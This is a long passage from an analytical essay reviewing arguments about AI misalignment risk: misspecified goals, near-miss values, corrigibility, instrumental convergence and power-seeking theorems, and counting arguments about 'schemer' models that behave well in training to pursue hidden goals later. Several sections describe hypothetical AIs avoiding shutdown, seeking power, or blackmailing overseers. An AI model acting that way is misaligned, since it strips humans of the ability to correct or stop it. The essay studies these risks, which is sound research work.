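Adding something to a goal can be as damaging as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three situations. The first is worth nothing, the second is a step towards the real goal in which the agent loses 1 at every moment, and the third is the real goal, worth a large amount M. Once the agent reaches the goal, it has to spend a long time in the first situation before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly give the second situation a reward of M/20, the agent gets the most reward by staying there permanently. By the designers' intended measure, it then loses 1 at every moment and never reaches the real goal.

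Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information designers would have to supply to make a goal safe. They considered an extremely capable agent with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They called a result catastrophic if it falls well below what an untrained agent would achieve by acting more or less at random. Such an agent is useless, but it is too incompetent to do much damage. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least this much information about what people want:

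bits needed ≥ D / p

Here D grows as the safety threshold rises above what an AI with an unrelated goal would achieve. It roughly reflects the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The term p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. It appears because one safe outcome isn't enough, since the agent may be unable to reach it. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the designers need to list about a million safe outcomes before the agent is likely to find one it can reach.

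The bound can be large or small depending on the numbers. Suppose safety requires a score of 0.5, and an AI with an unrelated goal would score about one in a million. D is then about 9 bits. If p is also one in a million, the designers need at least 9 million bits, or roughly one megabyte, which is tiny compared with modern training datasets. For an AI that maintains a company's software, however, Marklund and colleagues estimated that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

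They also assumed that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about the rest. But human values follow patterns. Someone who knows that people hate being burned can predict that they would hate it on any day of the week. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but they still assumed independence between groups. They doubted that better generalisation would solve the problem. Their theorem shows that a safe goal would be prohibitively complex if human values had almost no pattern a learner could use, but the main dispute is over how much pattern they have.

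### How hard the AI pushes

The same flawed goal can be helpful at first and ruinous later. In the example with three goods, value is the product of their amounts. If the world starts with two units of each good and six unused units, the value is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An AI that ignores the third good first spends the unused units on the other two, which raises the value to 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. People are delighted, but the AI then starts taking from the third good to increase the other two. The value drops to about 30 when the amounts are 5.5, 5.5 and 1, and to zero when they are 6, 6 and 0.

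Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a model of a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only the first two. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, optimising some flawed goal by a limited amount gives better results than leaving the agent untrained. Developers already limit optimisation, for instance by keeping a language model close to its earlier version during later training or by stopping the training early. However, an AI restrained in this way also achieves less.

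Carlsmith discusses a more general argument that slight errors become disastrous under extreme optimisation. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In familiar situations, a slightly wrong goal and the true goal favour similar things.
2. A very powerful optimiser searches far beyond familiar situations.
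3. Out there, the two goals no longer agree.
4. The best outcome by the wrong goal is therefore, by the true goal, no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is to say worthless.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because step 3 needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down, and different errors could behave very differently. He cites Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher who doubted in 2022 that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky's examples of slightly wrong values each remove an entire value, such as boredom or contact with reality, which is like setting the third good to zero. An AI that learned its values from a great deal of human behaviour might instead have all of them, but with somewhat wrong weights. It might also miss something that hardly ever varied in its training data, just as people describing a good holiday rarely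 mention the air.

Human disagreement gives another reason to doubt step 3. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite suburbs. In everyday life, charity is good and theft is wrong under nearly all of them. But with unlimited power, a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness would build a very different universe from one who wants only to prevent suffering. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of experience machines, which Yudkowsky considers ruined. If every small difference in values were fatal, nearly everyone would be a paperclip maximiser by everyone else's values, and a person who changed slightly after reading a book would be one by their own earlier values.

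Carlsmith finds this hard to accept, and thinks that a great many people in charge would produce a far better outcome than a world of paperclips. If he is right, goal space contains a region around any one person's values where the results are still decent. That region may not include the AIs that people build, whose values could differ from human ones in other ways. But its existence would count against the idea that only an exact copy of a person's values leads to a decent result.

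### Aiming at something simpler

So far the target has been human values, or something close to them, but an AI might be safe with much less. If it lets people correct it, switch it off or change its goal, it doesn't need to know everything they care about, because they can step in when something goes wrong. This property is usually called *corrigibility*. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection from one that doesn't but still allows people to stop it.

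Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete goal could still be useful in their model. One way is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it was. In the three-goods example, it would then leave the third good alone and stop at 5, 5 and 2, with a value of 50. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is for people to give the robot a new goal at regular intervals. If the robot might do anything between updates, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. People can do better if the robot never wastes resources, meaning that it lowers one attribute only to raise another. They can then tell it to pursue the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes require, and change the list as the world changes. In the example, they would add the third good as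 soon as it became scarce. Each short step makes things better, and if the robot also leaves omitted attributes alone between updates, the process ends at the best feasible state. This works only if the robot changes the world more slowly than people can react and never interferes with their power to replace its goal.

If an AI defers to people, the complexity of human values matters less, because people carry that complexity themselves. The argument that friendly goals are rare then depends on how hard it is to get deference right, which formal work on corrigibility studies. An AI isn't really deferential if it stops deferring when deferring would mean making far fewer paperclips.

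Supporters of simpler targets also hope that an AI will already have the right concepts. An AI that predicts human behaviour well probably needs some representation of what people want, just as a teacher can predict students' mistakes better by knowing the right answers. If so, the length of a description written from scratch is misleading, because a learner that already has the concept could need only a very short one, such as "the thing that these people are trying to get".

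Yudkowsky is sceptical. He expects AIs to share some human concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, because the boundaries of these concepts lie in the world. He expects less agreement on concepts about action, and least on concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on what takes humans effort. An AI that has nothing like effort may have no matching concept. He thinks human values and corrigibility both depend heavily on the human mind in this way.

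That is a good reason not to expect an AI to apply such concepts to itself as a person would, but a weaker reason to think it couldn't learn them. Biologists can work out what a bee finds attractive without being attracted to it, and an AI that writes explanations for people has good reason to learn what they find easy to understand. But, as with moral knowledge, an AI could learn a concept without caring about it, so something still has to make human concepts part of its goal.

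### Near misses

The 2012 draft *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* claims that the worst outcomes come from AIs that are close to friendly. In one example, an AI that truly loves humanity concludes, through a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to check, that people should be put down like an old, sick dog, so it releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy until they die. The draft compares the space around friendliness to a minefield and warns against using a mine detector that works by hitting the ground.

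A commenter on the draft summed up the argument by saying that designs close to friendliness can be much worse for people than random AIs that merely kill them. Because of human error, the commenter said, an attempt at friendliness will almost certainly produce either a random bad AI or one of these near misses, so it is not obvious that the attempt helps. Another commenter replied that people aren't nearly competent enough to get that close, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone.

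The draft also mentions that volumes behave strangely in spaces with many dimensions, which matters for near misses. Suppose goals vary along 20 independent dimensions, and a goal is friendly if it lies within distance 1 of the ideal and a near miss if it lies between distance 1 and distance 2. Doubling the radius of a ball in 20 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^20, so near misses take up about a million times as much space as friendly goals. Developers who could get within distance 2 of the ideal, but could aim no more precisely than that, would nearly always produce a near miss.

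It is less clear that a near miss would be worse than an ordinary failure. The Goodhart argument that Carlsmith discusses implies only that a slightly wrong goal ends up as worthless as a random one, but the draft needs the stronger claim that it can be worse than a random one. One plausible reason is that a paperclip maximiser has no use for living people, whereas an AI with a distorted version of human values may want to keep them alive and arrange their lives to fit those values. The draft adds that if a discovery in physics or mathematics threw an AI's values into confusion, people would be affected if the AI cared about them, but might not be if it ignored them.

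The clearest case is a goal with its sign reversed. Marklund and colleagues note that an AI that maximised the exact opposite of what people want would typically do far worse than one that pursued something unrelated. The ideal goal and its opposite differ by a single minus sign, so if closeness means similarity of description, one of the worst possible goals can be among the closest to the ideal. Some other near misses are nearly harmless. For example, the AI that undervalued the third good still achieved 86% of the best possible result.

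How far an AI's goal is from friendliness is a poor guide to how much harm it would do. An AI far from friendly may kill everyone as a side effect, one somewhat closer may keep people alive in conditions they would hate, and one closer still may give them a good life with a few flaws. In that case, harm would first rise and then fall as developers got closer to a friendly goal, and removing half of the errors from an AI's goal could make the outcome worse. If fixing even a few kinds of error can have this effect, developers need to know which errors remain as well as how many.

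## Whether goals that ignore humans are dangerous

Premise 3 is that most goals outside the friendly part of goal space are dangerous in a capable agent. Its defenders argue that even an AI with no hostility toward people, such as one that wants only to calculate the digits of pi, might take control because control would help it reach its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who complained that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker thought that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and that a machine could be intelligent without it. Defenders of premise 3 can accept this, because their argument doesn't require the AI to have that urge.

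### Means that suit many ends

This argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument and notes that nobody would need to program these drives in. Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. The pi-calculating AI has similar reasons to act against people, since they might switch it off and their atoms could become computer parts.

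In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims. The first is that things like resources and survival would be useful to agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents will probably pursue them. For example, Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to get it, because the attempt would take time and might fail.

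Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to threaten humanity. He says he wants money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. If "dangerous" means a threat to humanity, premise 3 is true only if most unfriendly AIs would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

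### A theorem about most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated part of the thesis mathematically. They modeled an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a number, and the agent acts to earn the most reward. They kept the world fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions were best for most reward functions.

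Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. The reward values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so the agent does best by continuing in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. Any four different values give the same result. With 999 outcomes available after continuing, the agent would do best by continuing in 99.9% of cases.

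The general theorem compares two actions when the possibilities that one opens up include a relabelled copy of those that the other opens up. In this theorem, "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled functions will favour the action with more possibilities as will favour the other one.

The proof relies on swapping values. Whenever shutdown has the highest value in the small example, swapping its value with that of a particular continuing outcome gives an assignment that favours continuing. Each assignment that favours shutdown is paired with a different one that favours continuing, so assignments that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

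A version of the theorem covers shutdown in larger worlds, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, although most of them don't resemble the game's scoring.

Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power as the best result it could achieve from its position, averaged over possible goals. If the values in the small example are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can get 0.5 on average, and one that can choose among the other three outcomes can get 0.75.

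### What the result depends on

The figure of 18 out of 24 depends on the agent being able to choose among the three outcomes. If continuing instead led to one of them at random, with equal probability, the agent would have to compare the value of shutdown with their average value. If shutdown and the three outcomes had the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, continuing would be better in only 12 of the 24 cases.

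The agent also has to be patient. Suppose continuing leads first to an empty corridor, from which the agent can reach the three outcomes. An agent that cares only about the next moment compares the corridor with shutdown, and random rewards favour each half the time.

The count applies the principle of indifference by giving every assignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If developers were ten times as likely to produce each of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown as each of the others, the probability that continuing was best would fall from 75% to about 23%. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffled versions matter only if a slightly different design or training run could easily have produced them.

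Thorstad objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the small example, engineers might replace shutdown with nine outcomes in which the AI is cut off from the world and counts sheep, goats or some other animal. There would then be twelve outcomes, and the best one would be harmless in 9 out of 12 cases, so by the theorem's reasoning harmlessness would be optimal for most goals.

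A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger is easy to remove. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the kinds of animal-counting about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means the number of outcomes doesn't determine what the agent will do, which undermines the original count too.

The second answer seems right for goals about the outside world. A paperclip maximiser gets no paperclips from counting sheep or goats, so adding more animals wouldn't tempt it. The informal argument for instrumental convergence still holds for such goals, because an agent usually has to keep running to change the world. Counting outcomes adds little support to that argument, since dividing them up differently can reverse the result.

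The step from avoiding shutdown to harming people is also unproven. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, and said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers them. They also cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal.

Turner later became much more critical of this use of his work. He came to see the theorem as a counting argument irrelevant to what training produces, and he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on such proofs. He argued that reward in modern training controls how strongly each experience changes a network's parameters, which doesn't imply that the finished network tries to get reward. The theorem can therefore be correct about optimal behaviour without describing the networks that developers get, whose goals have to be studied directly.

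### Random desires

Gallow imagined Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. She is no more likely to want one outcome than another, and knowing how much she wants one doesn't help predict how much she wants the others. In any single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

Some biases appear in more complicated decisions. When Sia has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, her probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. When she makes a series of decisions, she also tends to favour keeping her present desires and having more choices later. The bias towards more choices explains why random desires again favour continuing by three to one in the small example.

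However, Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. In one of his examples, Sia, an AI with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to prefer roulette because it can lead to more choices. Getting rid of humans might reduce the number of choices she faces, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

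He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination might still be unlikely.

Gallow's results are a serious problem for anyone who argues from complete ignorance about an AI's goals. But his random desires are very different from the goals people usually worry about. Even if we knew how much Sia liked a world with a million paperclips, we couldn't predict how much she would like a world with a million and one. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has more obvious uses for resources, so the strength of instrumental convergence depends on how common such goals are. How common they are depends on the measure used over possible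 goals, as does the share of goals that are friendly.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a partial defence of the thesis. It finds that power is useful in general, but that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, whether control of a steelworks or of a library gives more power depends on what the agent wants to do. But an agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome, so it can do at least as well, by any goal, as an agent with fewer possibilities. The thesis therefore predicts more about AIs that have a good chance of getting near-absolute power than about weaker ones.

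Two papers also question particular parts of the thesis. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal. The argument is roughly that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue something it wants. This may be right about rationality, but as Häggström points out, an agent considering a change of goal still judges it by the goal it already has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal, one based on probability and one based on fit, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

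### A little concern for people

An AI can have the wrong goal and still care about people. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That flaw is no reason to expect it to overthrow humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate their rivals, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might similarly want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

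This objection is weaker against an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Thorstad refuses to rob banks because he cares about the victims, whereas an indifferent AI would be deterred only by the effort of taking over and the risk of failing. It might still leave people alone if fighting them took a lot of resources or if they were useful to it, but these reasons could disappear as it became more powerful.

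How much concern for people would stop an AI from taking over depends on what it could gain. Suppose it counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each new paperclip factory as a gain of 1. If there is no limit to the total it can gain from factories, it will take over once doing so would bring more than 1,000 extra factories. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". If factories could never add more than 100 to its score, the same concern for people would always stop it.

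### Goals that need little

Some goals give an AI little reason to seek power even if it doesn't care about people. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to satisfy should make long-term investment less attractive.

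Turner and colleagues give a mathematical example in which seeking power is not the best choice for most goals. An agent chooses between two routes, and the one that gives it more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

Limiting a goal doesn't always make it safe. Bostrom considered an AI that wants to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always check again in case it miscounted. Suppose it is 99.99% sure, and could become 99.999% sure by turning a city into measuring equipment. This would raise its expected utility by only 0.00009, on a scale where success is worth 1. But if the AI gives no weight to the city or to the effort involved, even this small gain is a reason to go ahead.

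A small change to the goal would remove this reason. If the AI also counted the project as a loss of 0.001, it would stop, because further checking could gain it at most 0.0001. An AI could also stop as soon as a result was good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. But the engineers would have to make sure that the AI had this limit and didn't build a more ambitious AI to do the job.

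Limited goals can still be dangerous on a smaller scale. A milk-delivering AI that doesn't value people has little reason to take over the world. But like Yudkowsky's traffic controller, it has no reason to avoid harming pedestrians.

### How many goals are dangerous

An AI that delivers milk safely, or one that counts sheep in a sealed computer, is compatible with human interests. Whether it is friendly or only harmless depends on the standard, but either way the share of goals that are dangerous is smaller than the share that fall short of the ideal.

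Whether goals that ignore humans are dangerous could make a large difference to the argument. If only one goal in a million is close to ideal, AI development has to favour such goals by a factor of about a million to have an even chance of producing one, as calculated earlier. If another tenth of all goals were harmless, development would have to favour safe goals by a factor of only about nine to have an even chance of a safe result.

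Nobody knows whether the harmless share is close to a tenth, and that share also depends on the measure. Harmless goals may also be less common among the AIs that people choose to build. Few people want a machine that counts sheep, but companies have strong reasons to want agents that can pursue ambitious projects for months. Premise 3 is most plausible for such agents if they have open-ended goals and give no weight to people.

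## Whether a small share means a small probability

Suppose the first three premises are true, and only one possible goal in a million is safe for people. Premise 4 uses that share to predict whether an AI's goal will be safe, which can go badly wrong. Nearly every way of arranging a car's parts produces scrap, but it doesn't follow that car factories will fail. Carlsmith uses this example to show how a counting argument can leave out the power of the selection process. segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, compares such arguments to those of creationists, who quote odds like one in 10^150 against some product of evolution, as if it had been assembled at random.

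A combination lock shows how much selection can change the odds. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10^20 combinations, far too many to try. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 200 tries. Gradient descent gets roughly this kind of feedback, because it measures how each small change to a model affects the score. However, this feedback helps to find a friendly AI only if the score tracks friendliness, and an unfriendly AI might get good scores too.

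### The principle of indifference

The *principle of indifference* is the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when nothing is known about which outcomes a process favours. It gives the right answer for a fair die. A simple counting argument relies on it to get from "most goals are unfriendly" to "this AI will probably be unfriendly".

The rule's answer can depend on what one treats as the outcomes. The standard example is a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. If someone draws a chord at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to work this out:

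- **Random ends.** Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- **Random distance from the centre.** Pick any radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side only if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
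- **Random midpoint.** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side only if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method applies the principle of indifference correctly, but to different things. Geometry alone can't settle which answer is right, because the puzzle doesn't specify how the person draws the chord.

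Forecasts about AI have the same gap, because they also depend on the choice of measure. Giving every final goal the same probability conflicts with giving every setting of a network's parameters the same probability, because many settings might produce one goal and very few another.

Defenders of premise 4 can reasonably reply that Bertrand's three answers are fairly close together, but friendly goals may be rare under almost any measure that doesn't have friendliness built into it. If every possible setting of an enormous network's parameters had the same probability, a few settings would presumably produce a superintelligent AI, and only a tiny fraction of those AIs would be friendly. Making friendly AIs common would require adding a lot of very specific information to the measure.

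Critics answer that this is just a counting argument about measures. It assumes that the measure real AI development follows resembles most of the measures people can think of, which may be wrong. For example, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, and most might produce blobs of brain tissue. But animals that intelligent very often have legs, because evolution selected for bodies that could move around.

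Developers train models on huge amounts of human writing and then reward them for behaving acceptably. This adds specific information of the kind the defenders say is missing. The defenders are right that a process that has nothing to do with people is unlikely to produce friendliness, so training has to supply this information, but their reply doesn't show that training fails to do so.

Refusing to put any probability on friendliness is hard to keep up when there are decisions to make. Suppose someone offers you a billion dollars if advanced AI spares humanity, and you owe one cent if it doesn't. Almost anyone would accept, which implies a probability of survival above about one in 100 billion. But a person can accept lopsided bets like this one and still refuse bets near even odds. Such a person has a wide range of probabilities instead of a single number, which may be a sensible response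 to a process that nobody understands well.

### Schemers and two ways to count them

The best-known counting argument about modern AI concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training to pursue another goal later. The AI safety researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger gave versions of it in 2020 and 2022, and Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines it in detail. Unlike the simple argument about goal space, this one assumes that training will select a model that scores well, and it counts only those models.

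Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode, meaning each attempt at a task. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could want the coins, it could want something that nearly always comes with the coins, or it could want the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips. It collects coins because a good score makes it less likely that training will change its goal, and more likely that it will get a chance to pursue that goal later. The argument then runs as follows:

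1. A non-schemer needs one of a few specific goals to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*. He points out that step 2 assumes scheming would work, so that good behaviour in training helps the model's long-term goal. He also doubts step 4, because it treats training as a random pick from the high-scoring models. Schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them gradient descent produces, even if their scores are equal.

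He gives a numerical example of how quickly selection can outweigh a count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, or about 10^30 to one. If each step of gradient descent can cut the space of possible goals at least in half, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio. A very large training run might have more than a million steps. The number 2^100 is made up, but the example shows that an astronomical ratio need not be decisive.

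But a step that removes half of the schemer goals and half of the non-schemer goals doesn't change the ratio between them. The example therefore works only if some property of non-schemers gives them an advantage equal to 100 steps of extra training. Carlsmith thinks such an advantage is plausible, partly because schemers have to do reasoning that other models don't, and he regards it as an important source of hope.

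Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, the *hazy counting argument*. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't select one. The number of ways still matters. A model could also behave well in training because it wants its developers to get raises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility very little weight because it requires one peculiar goal. He describes the argument as unprincipled and informal, and says he would love a better version.

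An example Carlsmith used in a later debate makes the difference between the two arguments easier to see. Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that he ate Chinese food is about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but a third if every cuisine is equally likely. A person who knows nothing about Bob's tastes has no clear reason to choose one method over the other. But it would be strange to feel sure that he *didn't* eat Chinese food, partly because so many of the restaurants are Chinese.

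Carlsmith's overall estimate was that a model would have about a 25% chance of being a schemer if it was goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, able to understand its own situation, and trained with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He based this estimate on several arguments, but thought some form of the counting argument lay behind most of them.

### A parody about addition

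In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) tried to show that this reasoning fails by using it to prove something false, that neural networks always *overfit*. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function here is a list of one answer for each problem, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions. The network trains on 992 problems. A function that gets all of these right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions have perfect training scores. Only one of these functions is addition, and one picked at random from the rest would get about 5,000 of the new problems right, or one in 19,999.

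The parody then uses the same steps as the strict counting argument. A network has to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new problems, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. Far more functions overfit, so training should produce one of those. But networks trained on this task do get new problems right. By the same reasoning, larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are useless. Belrose and Pope report that larger networks usually do better.

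An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope cite, shows that neural networks can represent the useless functions, so their absence can't explain why training doesn't select them. The researchers changed the training score to reward a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. This produced networks with nearly perfect results in training that got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5% right. The bad networks usually had parameters similar to the good one's, and gradient descent could have ended up at one of them in ordinary training but didn't.

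Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference. They argued that it works for dice only because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. If we applied it to a future divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give everything a probability of 50%. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less, at most 1/250 of Carlsmith's figure, although the two estimates don't cover exactly the same cases.

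Carlsmith replied a day after the essay appeared. He agreed that hazy counting would have led people to take overfitting seriously before they had any evidence about it, but he didn't think this would have been unreasonable. Suppose you learn that Bob spent a different day playing golf, in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. A guess based on counting would have been wrong about that day, but this is little evidence about where Bob had dinner. If you learned instead that he had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city, that would be evidence about his taste in restaurants.

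The golf example may favour the counting argument too much. Golf and dinner involve different tastes, whereas the same training method would produce both overfitting and scheming. If gradient descent avoids one huge set of bad solutions, that is some reason to expect it to avoid another. The strength of that reason depends on why gradient descent avoids overfitting. Carlsmith pointed out that the usual explanation is a preference for simple functions, and it isn't obvious whether such a preference would work for or against schemers. An overfitting network performs badly on new problems, but a schemer competently pursues the same goal throughout, and only its behaviour changes when it has a chance to act on that goal.

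### Whether an AI has a goal to count

One could reject the parody and keep the counting argument by adopting the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that the principle of indifference should apply only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. For example, the speed and spin of a thrown die explain which face comes up, so one should first assign probabilities to speeds and spins, then derive those of the faces from them. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour in the same way, one may count goals but not behaviours. Unlike the argument about schemers, the parody would then break Huemer's rule, because it counts functions, which are patterns of behaviour.

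Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this sense *goal realism*. It fits a picture in which one part of an AI holds its goal and a separate part works out how to achieve whatever goal is there, much like the planner with a replaceable utility function. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a trained network has many habits that different situations trigger. On this view, people may find it useful to sum up those habits as a goal, but the habits are more basic than the goal.

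They argue that keeping the engine separate from the goal is inefficient, because the engine then has to retain information that might be useful for any goal. A network that specialises in the task it performs can discard most of this information. They also say that engineers tend to get better results by training a whole network for one task than by joining separately trained parts.

Even an AI with something like a goal slot might not behave as its goal suggests. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A second program, trained on records of past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The second program has only learned which features of a plan were associated with lawsuits in the past. If the system searched through an enormous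 number of plans, it would probably pick a silly one that scores well on those features, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Someone who described the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits might instead worry that a more powerful version would blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery.

A third reason comes from biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims to eat flies or small black dots, because where nearly all the dots are flies, the frog snaps at the same things either way. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think the problem is with the idea that frogs have such precise aims. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and gradient descent only has to do the same for AIs.

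These are good arguments against assuming that every trained network stores its goal in a distinct place, but they are less reassuring about capable agents in general. People also have brains full of overlapping habits, yet a person who wants to go to New York will look up flights, compare prices and find another route if a storm closes the airport. Wanting to get to New York helps explain all of this behaviour. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the essay, added that companies will deliberately build AIs with goals, and that some of those goals will not be quite what the designers intended. Belrose answered that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals in the ordinary sense. They had argued against goal realism only to counter one possible defence of the principle of indifference.

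Much of the original worry also remains under goal reductionism. If an AI's goal is a summary of its behaviour, then the worry is about how it will behave in situations that training didn't cover. Frogs that snap at black dots do well until someone fills the pond with black pellets. Evolution favoured drives that led people to have children, but South Koreans have the same drives along with contraception and expensive cities, and by 2022 their fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Behaving well in every situation met so far is easier than having exactly the right goal, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations.

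### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger, whose own version of the argument Carlsmith had cited, argued in the comments on the essay that the parody was wrong to count functions. A function is only a list of answers, and many different programs can produce the same list. If one counts programs, or settings of a network's parameters, the functions that generalise well are no longer rare.

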